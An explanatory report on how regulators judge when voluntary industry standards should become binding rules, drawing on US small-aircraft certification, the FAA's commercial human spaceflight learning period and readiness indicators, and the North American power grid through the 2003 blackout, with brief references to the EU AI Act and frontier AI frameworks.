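# Moving from voluntary industry standards to binding regulation: how readiness is judged, and what it means for frontier AI

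## What a staged transition is and how it can be triggered

Many industries write their own safety standards before any government regulates them. These standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores them may lose customers but breaks no law. A binding rule is a requirement in law or regulation that a government can punish companies for breaking. A staged transition is a planned move from voluntary standards to binding rules in steps, usually starting with a period in which the government holds its rules back. The question of when to end that period has come up in commercial spaceflight, electricity supply, consumer products, internet-connected devices and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Readiness indicators are the facts and measures people use to decide whether it is time for binding rules.

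### Voluntary consensus standards

In the United States, the usual definition of a voluntary consensus standard comes from Circular A-119, a policy document of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The definition depends on how a body writes a standard, not on what the standard contains. OMB (2016) lists five attributes of the procedure. Openness means any interested party can take part on equal terms and see how the work proceeds. Balance means a broad range of parties has a real part in the work and no single interest dominates the decisions. Due process covers public written procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way to settle conflicts. An appeals process means someone impartial hears complaints about procedure. Consensus means general agreement,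 though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

ASTM International uses such a procedure, according to a report to Congress by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and commercial space launches. ASTM is a standards body that dates from 1898 and has more than 12,500 standards. The FAA report distinguishes consensus standards from company standards, which a firm writes for its own use. A frontier safety framework, in which an AI company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, is a company standard in this sense.

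None of the five attributes concerns how much protection a standard gives, so a committee can follow every step and still produce a weak standard. OMB therefore tells agencies to assess separately the level of protection, the clarity of the wording, how widely the market already uses the standard, whether small firms can comply with it, and whether the agency could enforce it.

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, in preference to their own, to carry out their policy objectives. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and take part in their work where this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use something else if a consensus standard would be inconsistent with the law or "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation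 to the Office of Management and Budget.

That exception is wide, because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purpose, or more burdensome or less useful than another standard. Agencies still report using the exception fairly rarely. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counted 83 government-written standards in use in place of consensus ones, excluding those of the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently. Two of the 83 were new in the 2024 fiscal year. One of them covers warning labels on packets of button batteries. Consumer Product Safety Commission staff had reviewed 14 existing American and foreign standards and found none that met the labelling requirements Congress had set.

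The 1995 Act governs which standard an agency should use once it has decided to act, but it contains no test for when an agency should turn a voluntary standard into a binding rule. That test has to come from the laws for particular industries.

### Performance, process and prescription

Requirements differ in how much they leave for the company to decide, which affects how early a regulator can sensibly write them. The FAA distinguishes three types.

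With a performance-based requirement, the regulator sets the result and leaves the method to the company. For example, if the failure of an electrical system would prevent a small airplane from continuing to fly and land safely, the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) requires that lightning not adversely affect the system's function, either during the strike or afterward. The designer can use shielding, a backup system or something else to meet this requirement.

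Under a process-based requirement, a company must run a procedure for finding and controlling risks, document it and keep it up to date. The European Union's AI Act has one for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, lists a mandatory risk management system among the Act's duties for these systems. Regulators mostly use this type of requirement where there are many sources of risk and several workable ways to control each.

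A prescriptive requirement specifies the design itself. The US ban on candles with metal-cored wicks that contain lead is prescriptive because it rules out a material and gives candle makers no other way to show that a candle is safe.

Under OMB policy, US agencies should prefer performance standards where feasible. The FAA treats prescriptive rules as a last resort. But a company that knows only the result it must achieve may not know what evidence will satisfy the regulator, so someone has to supply the detail. Often a standards body does this, and a law can draw on its work in several ways.

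### Three ways for a law to use a standard

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is incorporation by reference. The regulator cites the standard in a regulation, and the standard's contents become law without being reprinted. For example, Reczek records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule for products that run on button batteries incorporates UL 4200A, so manufacturers now have to meet that standard's performance and labelling requirements.

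A regulation's reference to one edition of a standard can go out of date when the standards body issues the next, so OMB requires agencies to review and update their references in good time. Standards bodies also hold copyright in their texts and many charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. OMB tells agencies to consider that cost and to ask whether the standards body will put a free read-only copy online while a proposed rule is open for public comment.

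A presumption of conformity is looser. The law sets the requirements, and the authorities assume that whoever follows a recognised standard meets them. The EU's AI Act does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. These standards create the presumption once they appear in the EU's Official Journal, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show for itself that it meets the law.

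The third way is for the regulator to accept a standard as one means of compliance among others. The most complete example is the US rules for small aircraft.

### The 2016 rewrite of part 23

Part 23 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds. Until 2016 it classified them largely by weight and engine type and prescribed much of their design. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains why this approach stopped working. Light airplanes had once been simple. When manufacturers began to build fast, complex ones, the FAA tightened the rules for them, but some of the tighter rules also applied to simple ones. New technology often needed an exemption or special conditions, which took time and made costs hard to predict.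 An advisory committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign regulators concluded that prescriptive rules had become a major barrier to fitting safety equipment. In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to replace the prescriptive rules with performance-based ones and to use consensus standards to clarify how a particular design could meet them.

The FAA regulation *Accepted means of compliance* (2016) requires an applicant to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which may be a consensus standard. The FAA's guidance (2017) describes a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that achieves the safety intent of the regulation. The applicant lists the means it intends to use in its certification plan. Using standards that the FAA has already accepted is usually the fastest route. An applicant that wants to depart from them must identify each departure and explain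 why the design still meets the intent of the rule. FAA staff then weigh the technical quality of the proposal, the applicant's ability and the safety risk. The manufacturer can therefore choose its method, but it must achieve the required safety result and get the FAA's acceptance.

The FAA changes some industry standards before accepting them. Its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) announced the first 63 means of compliance, drawn from 30 ASTM standards, and only 46 of them followed the ASTM text exactly. The edits can be small. In the current list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November 2026, the FAA requires readers of a guide on analysing an aircraft's electrical load to replace "should" with "must" throughout. It had accepted the same edition of that guide in 2025 without this change.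 The new wording turns advice into obligation, a distinction that a committee writing for voluntary use has little reason to be strict about. The FAA intends the list for traditional airplanes, and makers of novel designs may have to propose their own means of compliance.

The FAA published the new part 23 rule on 30 December 2016 but delayed its start by eight months, to 30 August 2017, because engineers in the agency and in industry needed training and industry needed time to develop new means of compliance. The FAA still did not accept the first ASTM standards until May 2018, more than eight months after the rule took effect. Manufacturers could get airplanes certified in the meantime because the FAA continued to accept the old prescriptive provisions as a means of compliance. An industry that has never had binding rules lacks that fallback. Part 23 is only a partial guide for such an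 industry, because aircraft makers were already regulated and the rewrite changed the kind of rule they faced.

In *A Break from Tradition*, Griffin and Takahashi (2023) criticize the model as a substantial departure from the tradition of American aviation law and discuss where it may be legally vulnerable.

### Dates, events and conditions

A trigger starts the move to binding rules. The simplest trigger is a date. Under the EU's amended AI Act, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. Companies can plan around a date, but it arrives whether or not anything is ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out about the EU date. Legislatures also sometimes move dates.

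Some dates only lift a ban on making rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* describes the learning period, during which US law bars the FAA from issuing most rules on the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. The period now runs until 1 January 2028. The FAA may then start writing rules, but the process is slow. The part 23 rules took more than three years from the start of rulemaking in September 2013 to the final text, even though the industry largely supported them.

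An event, typically an accident, can also be a trigger. Even during the learning period, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. An event trigger requires no forecasting, but somebody may get hurt first, and a power like the FAA's applies only to the feature that failed, not to one that might fail next.

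A condition makes the rules apply once something is in place, such as a finished standard. The European Commission proposed this for the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk duties would have applied at most six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards and compliance tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. In principle, a condition is the trigger that best matches readiness, but someone has to certify that it has been met, and companies that will be bound by the rules can gain from finishing late if they also help write the standard. The usual remedy is a long-stop date, when the rules apply whether or not the condition has been met.

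### What has to be ready

Readiness can refer to the industry, its standards or the regulator, and the FAA grouped its indicators for spaceflight in roughly this way. Evidence of an industry's readiness includes its size, its safety and what customers use it for. The readiness of standards depends on whether they exist, whether companies follow them and whether anyone checks. Without checks by an independent body, known as third-party verification, the public has to rely on each company's word. A regulator needs legal authority and enough people who understand the technology.

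These do not all become ready at the same time. When the FAA published the new part 23, small-aircraft manufacturing was a mature industry, but many of the standards were unfinished and the agency's own engineers still needed training. The existence of a standard is also weak evidence of readiness. A voluntary standard on lead in candlewicks existed before the US rule, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission found it technically unsound and thought manufacturers were unlikely to substantially comply with it, according to the reasons Reczek reproduces.

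The basic case for delaying binding rules is that early rules can freeze a technology that is still changing, and that companies need standards before they can turn legal duties into daily practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the second reason for the delay to the AI Act. But waiting leaves people exposed to avoidable risks, and a voluntary standard does not bind a company that declines to follow it. Congress recognized both concerns in the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, finding that as the industry matures, regulation should "neither stifle technology development nor expose crew or space flight participants to avoidable risks".

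## Commercial human spaceflight in the United States

Commercial human spaceflight offers the fullest record of a government trying to judge readiness, because Congress required measures of it by law. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 directed the Secretary of Transportation, who acts through the FAA in these matters, to specify "key industry metrics" to show when the industry and the department might be ready for a safety framework that could include regulations. Over the next ten years, the FAA, a research organization, the industry's advisory committee and a rulemaking committee all considered the question and disagreed about the answer, though they had much the same facts.

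The industry is small. Scaled Composites made the first commercial flight to space in June 2004 with SpaceShipOne. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 commercial missions with people aboard by May 2025, more than half of them since the start of 2021. Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic have flown customers on suborbital trips, which reach space and return within minutes, while SpaceX carries NASA astronauts and private customers into orbit. The FAA licenses these launches to protect people on the ground. That role is undisputed, but there is disagreement over regulation to protect the people on board.

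### How eight years became twenty-three

In 2004 Congress gave the FAA authority to protect the occupants of commercial spacecraft and, in the same law, suspended most of that authority for eight years. According to the FAA, the suspension was meant to give companies time to start commercial flights and accumulate safety lessons. By 2012 their vehicles were still in development, so Congress extended this learning period to October 2015.

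The 2015 Act extended the learning period by another eight years, to 1 October 2023. This time Congress also required the FAA to report every 30 months on the industry's progress with voluntary consensus standards, to propose metrics of readiness by August 2016, and to commission an independent review. The FAA also had to report by March 2018 on which activities best suited a new safety framework, and to update that report by March 2022. It missed all three deadlines. The metrics came in 2017 and the framework report in February 2019. The update is dated 29 September 2023, two days before the learning period was due to end.

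Congress used three stopgap laws on federal budgets and aviation to extend the restriction to 1 January, 9 March and then 11 May 2024. A larger FAA funding law extended it to the end of that year. The National Space Society, an advocacy group that supported the extension, said the extra months would give Congress time to pass a commercial space law extending the restriction further. Congress instead used the annual defense bill of December 2024 to extend it to 1 January 2028. SpaceNews reported that the same bill also extended the government's commitment to pay third-party claims that exceed a launch company's insurance, to September 2028.

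Before that last extension, the major industry groups had asked Congress to wait until the industry was more mature, had a shared base of safety knowledge and had made more progress on standards, but the FAA had said no extension was necessary. Unlike the 2015 Act, the 2024 law required no new or updated reports on readiness. The Congressional Research Service, in an update of 17 November 2026, still gives 1 January 2028 as the end date and treats a further extension as an open choice for Congress. One bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have kept the restriction until October 2031, and another for five years from enactment.

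The reason for the 2012 extension no longer applies, since all three companies have now carried private customers. It is harder to tell whether they have built up the safety lessons Congress had in mind in 2004, because Congress never specified how many lessons or flights would be enough.

### Informed consent and the accident exception

In the meantime, US law relies on disclosure. Before a flight, the operator must tell each customer in writing about the risks of space travel and of its own vehicle, including the vehicle's safety record. It must also state that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The customer signs a consent form and receives emergency training. Customers, operators and the government waive claims against one another. In 2017, the FAA counted six states with laws that shield operators from civil liability, except for gross negligence.

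The FAA still has some rules for occupants, because it treats the crew as part of the system that protects the public. A pilot who blacks out could endanger people on the ground, so the agency can set medical and training requirements for crew, and basic requirements for life support, without breaching the restriction.

Operators regard informed consent as a success. In comments on the FAA's draft 2023 report, the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC, 2023), through which the industry then advised the FAA, credited the regime with enabling rapid growth and innovation. It wanted consent to remain central until flights are routine, which it thought could take decades. The regime suits people who fly for adventure and can easily decline better than people who fly as part of their job. It also depends on what the operator can disclose, and an operator with a short flight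 record does not know its own risk very precisely.

Only one event has qualified for the learning period's exception for serious accidents and close calls. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a suborbital craft that Virgin Galactic planned to use for tourists, broke up during a test flight over California. One pilot died and the other was injured. The FAA issued no rule afterward. The law permitted a rule but did not require one, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend new regulations.

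So the exception allows the FAA to write rules after a fatal accident but does not require it to. A crash that killed paying passengers might still lead to rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that a high-profile accident could put pressure on Congress and the FAA to create rules quickly, whether or not anyone was ready. Some people who want the learning period to end make this argument, and say they would prefer rules written slowly and with the industry's agreement to rules written in response to a disaster.

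### The FAA's 22 indicators

The FAA delivered its metrics, which it called indicators, in 2017. It assumed that growth depends on attracting customers beyond the first enthusiasts, and that these customers will expect more safety. It also assumed that a safety framework should become broader and deeper as the industry matures, and that the public's expectations will rise as the purpose of flying changes from adventure to work and then to transportation. In the FAA's view, the federal government will probably need to regulate spaceflight once it is a form of transportation, but until then the industry may lead, with limited government involvement.

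The agency used these premises to derive three sets of indicators covering eight areas. The last column of the table gives the situation the agency described at the time.

| Set | Area | Indicators | Situation in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry readiness | Purpose of flying | How far people fly for adventure; as part of their occupation; as a mode of transportation | Hundreds had signed up for suborbital flights, mainly for adventure |
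| Industry readiness | Size and complexity | Number of suppliers of orbital or suborbital flight; number of suppliers of similar types of flight; breadth of the supplier network; extent of international operations | No active US commercial provider of human spaceflight |
| Industry readiness | Safety | Evidence of unsafe operations; difficulty in attracting new customers; insurers' willingness to cover flights | Hard to assess, since no licensed vehicle had carried a customer |
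| Progress toward a framework | Voluntary safety reporting | Companies' internal systems for reporting possible precursors to accidents; sharing of safety data between companies in a common format | Reporting only within companies, with limited FAA insight into it |
| Progress toward a framework | Voluntary consensus standards | Consensus on top-level performance standards; standards in high-priority areas; a robust set of standards | None that the industry at large had accepted |
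| Progress toward a framework | Compliance | Companies' own checks that they follow the standards; checks by a third party | No standards to comply with |
| FAA readiness | Authority | Status of the learning period | Congress had barred most occupant safety rules until 2023 |
| FAA readiness | Expertise | Help in creating elements of a framework; engagement with industry on standards; published safety practices; experience of taking part in a space safety framework | Recommended practices published in 2014; active in standards work |

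The FAA's list of indicators covers sensible topics and includes the regulator as well as the industry, but it has serious gaps as a test of readiness. The FAA set no threshold for any indicator and did not weight them. It explained that the indicators were not necessarily pass/fail, and that this left Congress the greatest flexibility over when and how to make a transition. That flexibility is useful to a legislature, but it also means that nobody could prove a judgment of "ready" or "not ready" wrong, whatever the state of the industry.

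For several indicators, it is unclear which direction counts as progress. Evidence of unsafe operations might mean the industry is too immature for rules, or that it urgently needs them. Trouble attracting customers could also be read either way. The list mixes signs that rules are necessary with signs that they are feasible, and these can conflict.

The authority indicator consists of the status of the learning period, so the restriction on rulemaking counts as evidence about whether to lift that restriction. The FAA cannot improve on this indicator because only Congress can change the learning period.

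The premises also don't fit well with what the FAA later concluded. In 2017, the FAA expected suborbital flight for transportation to be decades away. If industry may lead until then, a strict reader of the 2017 report would have expected binding rules much later than the FAA proposed in 2023.

### Standards and ASTM committee F47

Three of the 22 indicators concern voluntary consensus standards, and two more concern compliance with them. The industry was slow to develop such standards. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association founded in 2006, set up a standards committee in 2012 and began work on four standards. By late 2016 it had approved two, one on handling propellant and one on giving notice of hazardous tests. In November 2016 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics added a standard on the loads that occupants' bodies place on a suborbital vehicle.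 The FAA knew of no consensus standard specific to human spaceflight that the industry as a whole had accepted.

In 2010, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety issued safety requirements covering the whole commercial spacecraft. It planned to certify vehicles against them but had certified none by 2017. COMSTAC found the association unresponsive to industry concerns and in 2014 recommended that the FAA oppose further standards developed in that way. A company cannot satisfy the FAA's indicators with a standard that its competitors reject, so these companies could effectively block evidence of their own readiness.

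The Federation then turned to ASTM International, whose standards the FAA was preparing to accept for small aircraft. Fifty-two people attended an organizational meeting in Washington in October 2016, including FAA staff, who had no vote. In November ASTM approved F47, a committee on commercial spaceflight. It has subcommittees for occupant safety in suborbital and orbital vehicles, and others for uncrewed vehicles, spaceports and liaison with regulators. Its first job was to plan which standards to write first, since a small industry has few engineers to spare for committee work. The FAA called the committee's creation a significant accomplishment, although the committee had not yet written a standard.

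In April 2016, COMSTAC had agreed with the FAA on a possible sequence. Standards would come before any licensing of occupant safety, and routine travel would come before anything more demanding, such as vehicle certification. This sequence sets a condition for each stage and is easier to follow than the 22 indicators, but it did not specify how many standards would be enough or how many flights a year would count as routine.

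### From "not ready" to "ready"

In February 2019 the FAA reported to Congress that the industry was not ready for the transition. In September 2023 it reported that both the industry and the agency were "ready to develop and transition to a new safety framework".

The amount of flying had changed the most. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted one commercial operation with people aboard in 2019, one in 2020, 11 in 2021, nine in 2022 and 12 in 2023. Other indicators had changed much less. The FAA acknowledged in 2023 that the industry still had no shared system for reporting safety data and that standards were "not as advanced as expected". It also conceded that its indicators had no specific, measurable metrics. The 2023 conclusion was therefore a judgment that relied on the industry's growth, and nobody outside the agency could reproduce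 it from the indicators.

The conclusion refers only to readiness "to develop" a framework, which is a weaker claim than readiness to obey one. The FAA proposed to proceed in phases and to regulate only as far as necessary. It first revised its recommended practices for occupant safety, which are not binding, and hoped standards bodies would use them as a starting point. The revision, published in September 2023, lists medical limits for passengers and exposure to ionizing radiation among its notable omissions. The agency had already set up a rulemaking committee of industry representatives and other experts in April 2023, and planned to draft performance-based rules after hearing from it.

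The FAA also thought the lack of rules may have contributed to how few standards companies had published, because it gave them less reason to write any. Performance-based rules would give a standards committee boundaries and a direction, because the committee would know which results its standards had to achieve. If the FAA was right, making finished standards a condition for regulation is circular, since the lack of regulation is part of why the standards are unfinished.

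Industry representatives explained the same facts differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rulemaking committee suggested in 2025 that the pace of standards matched the industry's minimal growth and how much companies were still learning. On this view, a standard written too early would be based on guesswork, and a rule would only make people guess sooner. William Gerstenmaier, a senior SpaceX executive, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2023 that premature rules could hold back technologies that would improve safety.

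Standards should speed up as a rule or firm deadline approaches if missing rules are the obstacle, and as flights increase if the obstacle is missing experience. American spaceflight has not provided a clear test, because Congress has moved every deadline so far. Small aircraft offer some support for the FAA's view that missing rules are the obstacle, since the agency accepted the first ASTM standards for them after the new rule took effect. But those manufacturers already had decades of experience with flying and certification.

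This record gives less support to the learning period itself. If protection from regulation gave companies room to write standards, they should have produced a good set in nearly two decades, but GAO said in 2024 that standards specific to human safety were developing slowly. The independent review that Congress had ordered did not find that the restriction had helped.

### The independent review and the industry's reply

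The FAA commissioned that review from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) draws on published literature and public data examined between May and December 2022, and on interviews with people from government, industry and standards bodies. Its own assessment of readiness uses a framework borrowed from the energy sector.

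The researchers could not score the industry on the FAA's indicators. Many indicators lacked a definition, a unit or a time frame, so no one could set a target or say confidently how much progress companies had made. Where an indicator was clear enough to measure, companies often owned the data and treated them as proprietary. For the same reason, the researchers could not directly examine individual companies' safety practices. They found that standards bodies had produced some relevant standards, but the industry as a whole had not adopted any single set, and people in the field agreed that much work remained.

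Interviewees struggled to name any clear threshold, based on these indicators or others, for ending the restriction. Most rejected a single yes-or-no judgment for the whole industry and thought that some parts of its operations might be ready for some kinds of rule while others were not.

Ligor and colleagues added five factors of their own:

- whether companies have access to the regulatory process and understand it
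- how certain future regulation is
- whether rules could support both public safety and the development of the technology
- the environmental effects, costs and security issues that a rule would bring
- whether a rule or law could win enough political and social acceptance to pass

These factors fill a gap in the FAA's list, which includes little about the quality of the rules or the politics of adopting them, but they are no easier to measure. The researchers accepted that part of the question is a value judgment, such as how to divide risk between the individual passenger and the company.

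They advised letting the restriction lapse, continuing the work on standards, setting up rulemaking committees and giving the FAA more resources. They did not recommend any particular safety rule or say when one would be appropriate, so their advice does not depend on a finding that the industry had passed the test. Ending the restriction would only let the FAA propose rules, which would then have to go through public comment and might face a benefit-cost analysis.

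COMSTAC agreed with much of the assessment but reached the opposite conclusion. In its July 2023 comments, it objected that the FAA had not shown how it measured the indicators or which milestones it expected the industry to reach, so nobody could verify the claim of readiness. It pointed out that only three companies were flying people, that their vehicles were very different, and that their flights were infrequent and irregular. All the American operators then flying people were on the committee, and they unanimously called the learning period crucial.

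The committee's six recommendations were less absolute. It asked the FAA to explain its analysis, support work on standards with staff and incentives, and update its recommended practices before doing anything else. It also wanted a say in the scope, membership and pace of the rulemaking committee, more money for any new work on human spaceflight, and protection for the FAA's existing licensing duties.

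The objection about metrics is correct, and the RAND review supports it, but the same indicators also cannot show that the industry is unready. The outcome therefore depends on who has to prove the case. COMSTAC wanted the FAA to prove that the industry was ready before the restriction ended, while the RAND researchers were content to let it end and have the FAA justify each new rule. Operators have a commercial interest in COMSTAC's approach. They also hold the data that would allow a better measurement, and they have been reluctant to share it, partly because regulation might force them to disclose sensitive information. The RAND researchers found no quantifiable evidence for that concern.

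### Why the flight record cannot settle the question

There have been far too few flights for the accident record to show whether the vehicles are safe, so it cannot settle these arguments.

The Congressional Research Service counts one catastrophic failure, the 2014 crash, in 36 commercial suborbital launches with people aboard, a rate of 2.78%. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to the International Space Station to show that their spacecraft design has no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, or 0.37%. The suborbital rate is more than seven times that limit, but one failure is too little data to estimate the underlying risk precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to about 14.5%, so the true risk could be several times lower than NASA's limit or as high as one flight in seven.

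The clean record of commercial orbital missions is weak evidence that they are safe. About 15 had flown by May 2025, and none ended in a catastrophic failure. Even if the real chance of losing a crew were 18% per flight, 15 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Suppose that a regulator wants to show with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1 in 270. If the chance of loss is *p* on every flight and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1/270, that chance must fall to 5% or less before a clean record rules out a risk this high:

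(269/270)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(269/270) ≈ 807.3

It would take 808 flights without a loss, or about 67 years at the 2023 rate of 12 flights a year. One loss would raise the number needed to about 1,280 flights.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every flight repeated the same experiment. The industry flies several dissimilar vehicles, and companies modify them. Hundreds of safe flights by a capsule that lands under a parachute provide little evidence about the safety of a winged craft that lands on a runway. The safety record also depends on which flights are counted. The FAA thought it imprudent to judge future licensed vehicles by one vehicle's test program, and without that program's crash the suborbital record would contain no catastrophic failures.

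A regulator that waits for the flight record will therefore wait decades, and COMSTAC's condition that flights become routine would cause a similar delay. NASA judged designs without waiting for that record. It used probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely the parts of a system are to fail and combine those estimates into a risk for the whole mission. The result depends on the quality of the analysis, so someone independent has to check it.

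Near misses are another source of evidence, because they happen more often than disasters. The best argument for the FAA's indicators on safety reporting is that companies that pooled their data on faults and close calls could learn about a weakness before it killed anyone. The FAA acknowledged in 2017 that anonymity is hard to protect in an industry with so few companies, since a description of the fault may identify the company. US law protects safety data that airlines voluntarily share with the government but has no equivalent safeguard specific to commercial spaceflight.

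### The regulator's own readiness

The FAA has assessed its own readiness as well as the industry's, and outsiders have been more doubtful that the agency is ready. GAO found in 2024 that the agency was preparing for wider oversight by drawing on existing staff, recruiting new ones and consulting the rulemaking committee. It also found that the commercial space office had trouble filling posts and was regularly below its authorized staffing level. COMSTAC reported a backlog of launch and reentry license applications and feared that work on occupant safety would make it worse. The companies making this complaint have an interest in it because they need those licenses, but GAO's staffing findings support it.

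The FAA also has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight while regulating it. A GAO official told Congress in 2021 that this dual role could create a conflict of interest. Congress removed a similar duty from the agency's work on aviation in 1996 after a high-profile accident. Still, the agency argued in 2023 that the learning period should end, against the wishes of the companies it is supposed to promote.

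The FAA's rulemaking committee reported in April 2025, about six months later than planned. According to the Congressional Research Service, it concluded that the industry "remains in an early development phase" and found no urgent need for a new safety framework. It shared COMSTAC's concerns about the FAA's resources. It also recommended that the FAA replace the indicators it had published eight years earlier with a list that better captures the state of both the industry and the regulator.

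Some of the FAA's own indicators may have worsened since then. In 2017 the agency counted its engagement with industry as evidence of its expertise. It terminated COMSTAC in 2025, and the rulemaking committee ended with its final report, so the FAA now has no formal body through which the industry can advise it. The rulemaking committee had asked for a permanent body. In April 2025 the head of the commercial space office was also reportedly about to leave, and industry officials worried about the loss of senior staff.

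Some people in the industry would rather weigh the costs and benefits of each proposed rule than assess whether the industry is ready for regulation. Federal policy may require such an analysis anyway. It is narrower than an assessment of readiness, and people can check it against the text of a specific rule. But it requires estimates of how many injuries a rule would prevent, which are hard to make from the short flight record. The FAA also cannot propose a general occupant safety rule for analysis while the restriction lasts.

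The length of rulemaking also affects the choice of date. In 2023 the FAA estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of the rulemaking committee, which put it in April 2028. It had allowed the committee 18 months, leaving about three and a half years for drafting, public comment and revision. If that work begins only when the learning period ends on 1 January 2028, the same schedule gives a final rule around mid-2031, or early 2033 if the FAA has to repeat the committee stage. Preparation before 2028 could save some time. Until a rule takes effect, passengers will continue to fly under informed consent.

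## The North American power grid

Electricity companies in the United States and Canada began following shared voluntary rules in the 1960s, whereas the commercial spaceflight industry had agreed on almost no standards when Congress first asked whether it was ready for regulation. By the late 1990s, the electricity industry's own standards body was asking Congress to make the voluntary rules binding. Congress did so in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

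### Voluntary rules and peer pressure

Power companies across most of eastern North America share one grid. Their generators have to turn in step, supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a fault in one company's area can spread to its neighbors within seconds. Companies therefore had their own reasons to agree on operating rules, and in 1962 they formed an informal committee that wrote voluntary guides. A blackout in November 1965 cut off power to 30 million people, and in June 1968 the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), as a federal commission had recommended. NERC is now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), was mainly an economic regulator of electric utilities until 2005.

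NERC maintained policies for operating the grid and guides for planning it, but it could not penalize a company that ignored them. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes a system that relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Each company depended on its neighbors, so each had a reason to complain about a careless one. Competition in wholesale power weakened this arrangement in the 1990s, because a company could gain an advantage by spending less on reliability while much of the harm from a failure would fall on others.

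NERC's board stated in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory, according to *Milestones*, NERC's timeline of its standards. In January 1997 the board voted to require its regional councils to comply with all its policies, instead of only making their best efforts. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997) quotes the board's explanation that "peer pressure will not be sufficient". But the vote gave NERC no legal power. Later that year an expert panel appointed by NERC and a Department of Energy task force both called for binding rules. In February 1999 NERC's board approved the text of a bill, which private utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers supported. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, none of which passed.

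The grid was well advanced toward binding regulation in 1999, judged by the indicators the FAA later used for spaceflight. It had an established set of standards, a body to maintain them and an industry that wanted enforcement. It lacked only an act of Congress. Earlier blackouts had led to weaker measures. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never did. After two blackouts in the West in 1996, some companies there agreed by contract to pay fines for breaking certain standards.

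### The blackout of August 2003

One of NERC's most important rules was performance-based. Operators had to run the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator would not set off a chain of failures. After such a loss, they had at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive another.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 3:05 that afternoon, the system could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not understand how weak the system had become. Shortly after 4 p.m., the failures spread across parts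 of eight states and Ontario. Some areas of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

NERC identified seven violations of its rules, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, and it did not warn neighboring systems. It was not using its tools for analyzing the state of the grid, and its monitoring equipment did not alert operators to the danger. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which coordinated reliability across the region, committed two more. It relied on data that were not real-time and did not notify other coordinators of the problem. The seventh was that the Midwest operator and PJM, its eastern neighbor, lacked procedures for handling a problem near their shared border.

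The rules were also defective. NERC's policy on joint procedures was so vague that the investigators could not identify exactly how the two coordinators had violated it. Some requirements were ambiguous enough for FirstEnergy to interpret them as allowing its inadequate practices. NERC had set no requirements for controlling trees near power lines, and contact with trees had shut down all three high-voltage lines. People at NERC and in the industry knew that some standards lacked detail but had been slow to fix them. Regional councils audited companies inconsistently, and a company that failed an audit did not have to correct anything.

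The Task Force still concluded that if companies had followed the existing rules, the disturbance would either not have occurred or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area. This conclusion is counterfactual, but it has a plausible mechanism. The investigators found that FirstEnergy could have kept the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio by deliberately cutting off enough customers in time. Although the detailed rules had gaps, the general duty to restore a safe state applied.

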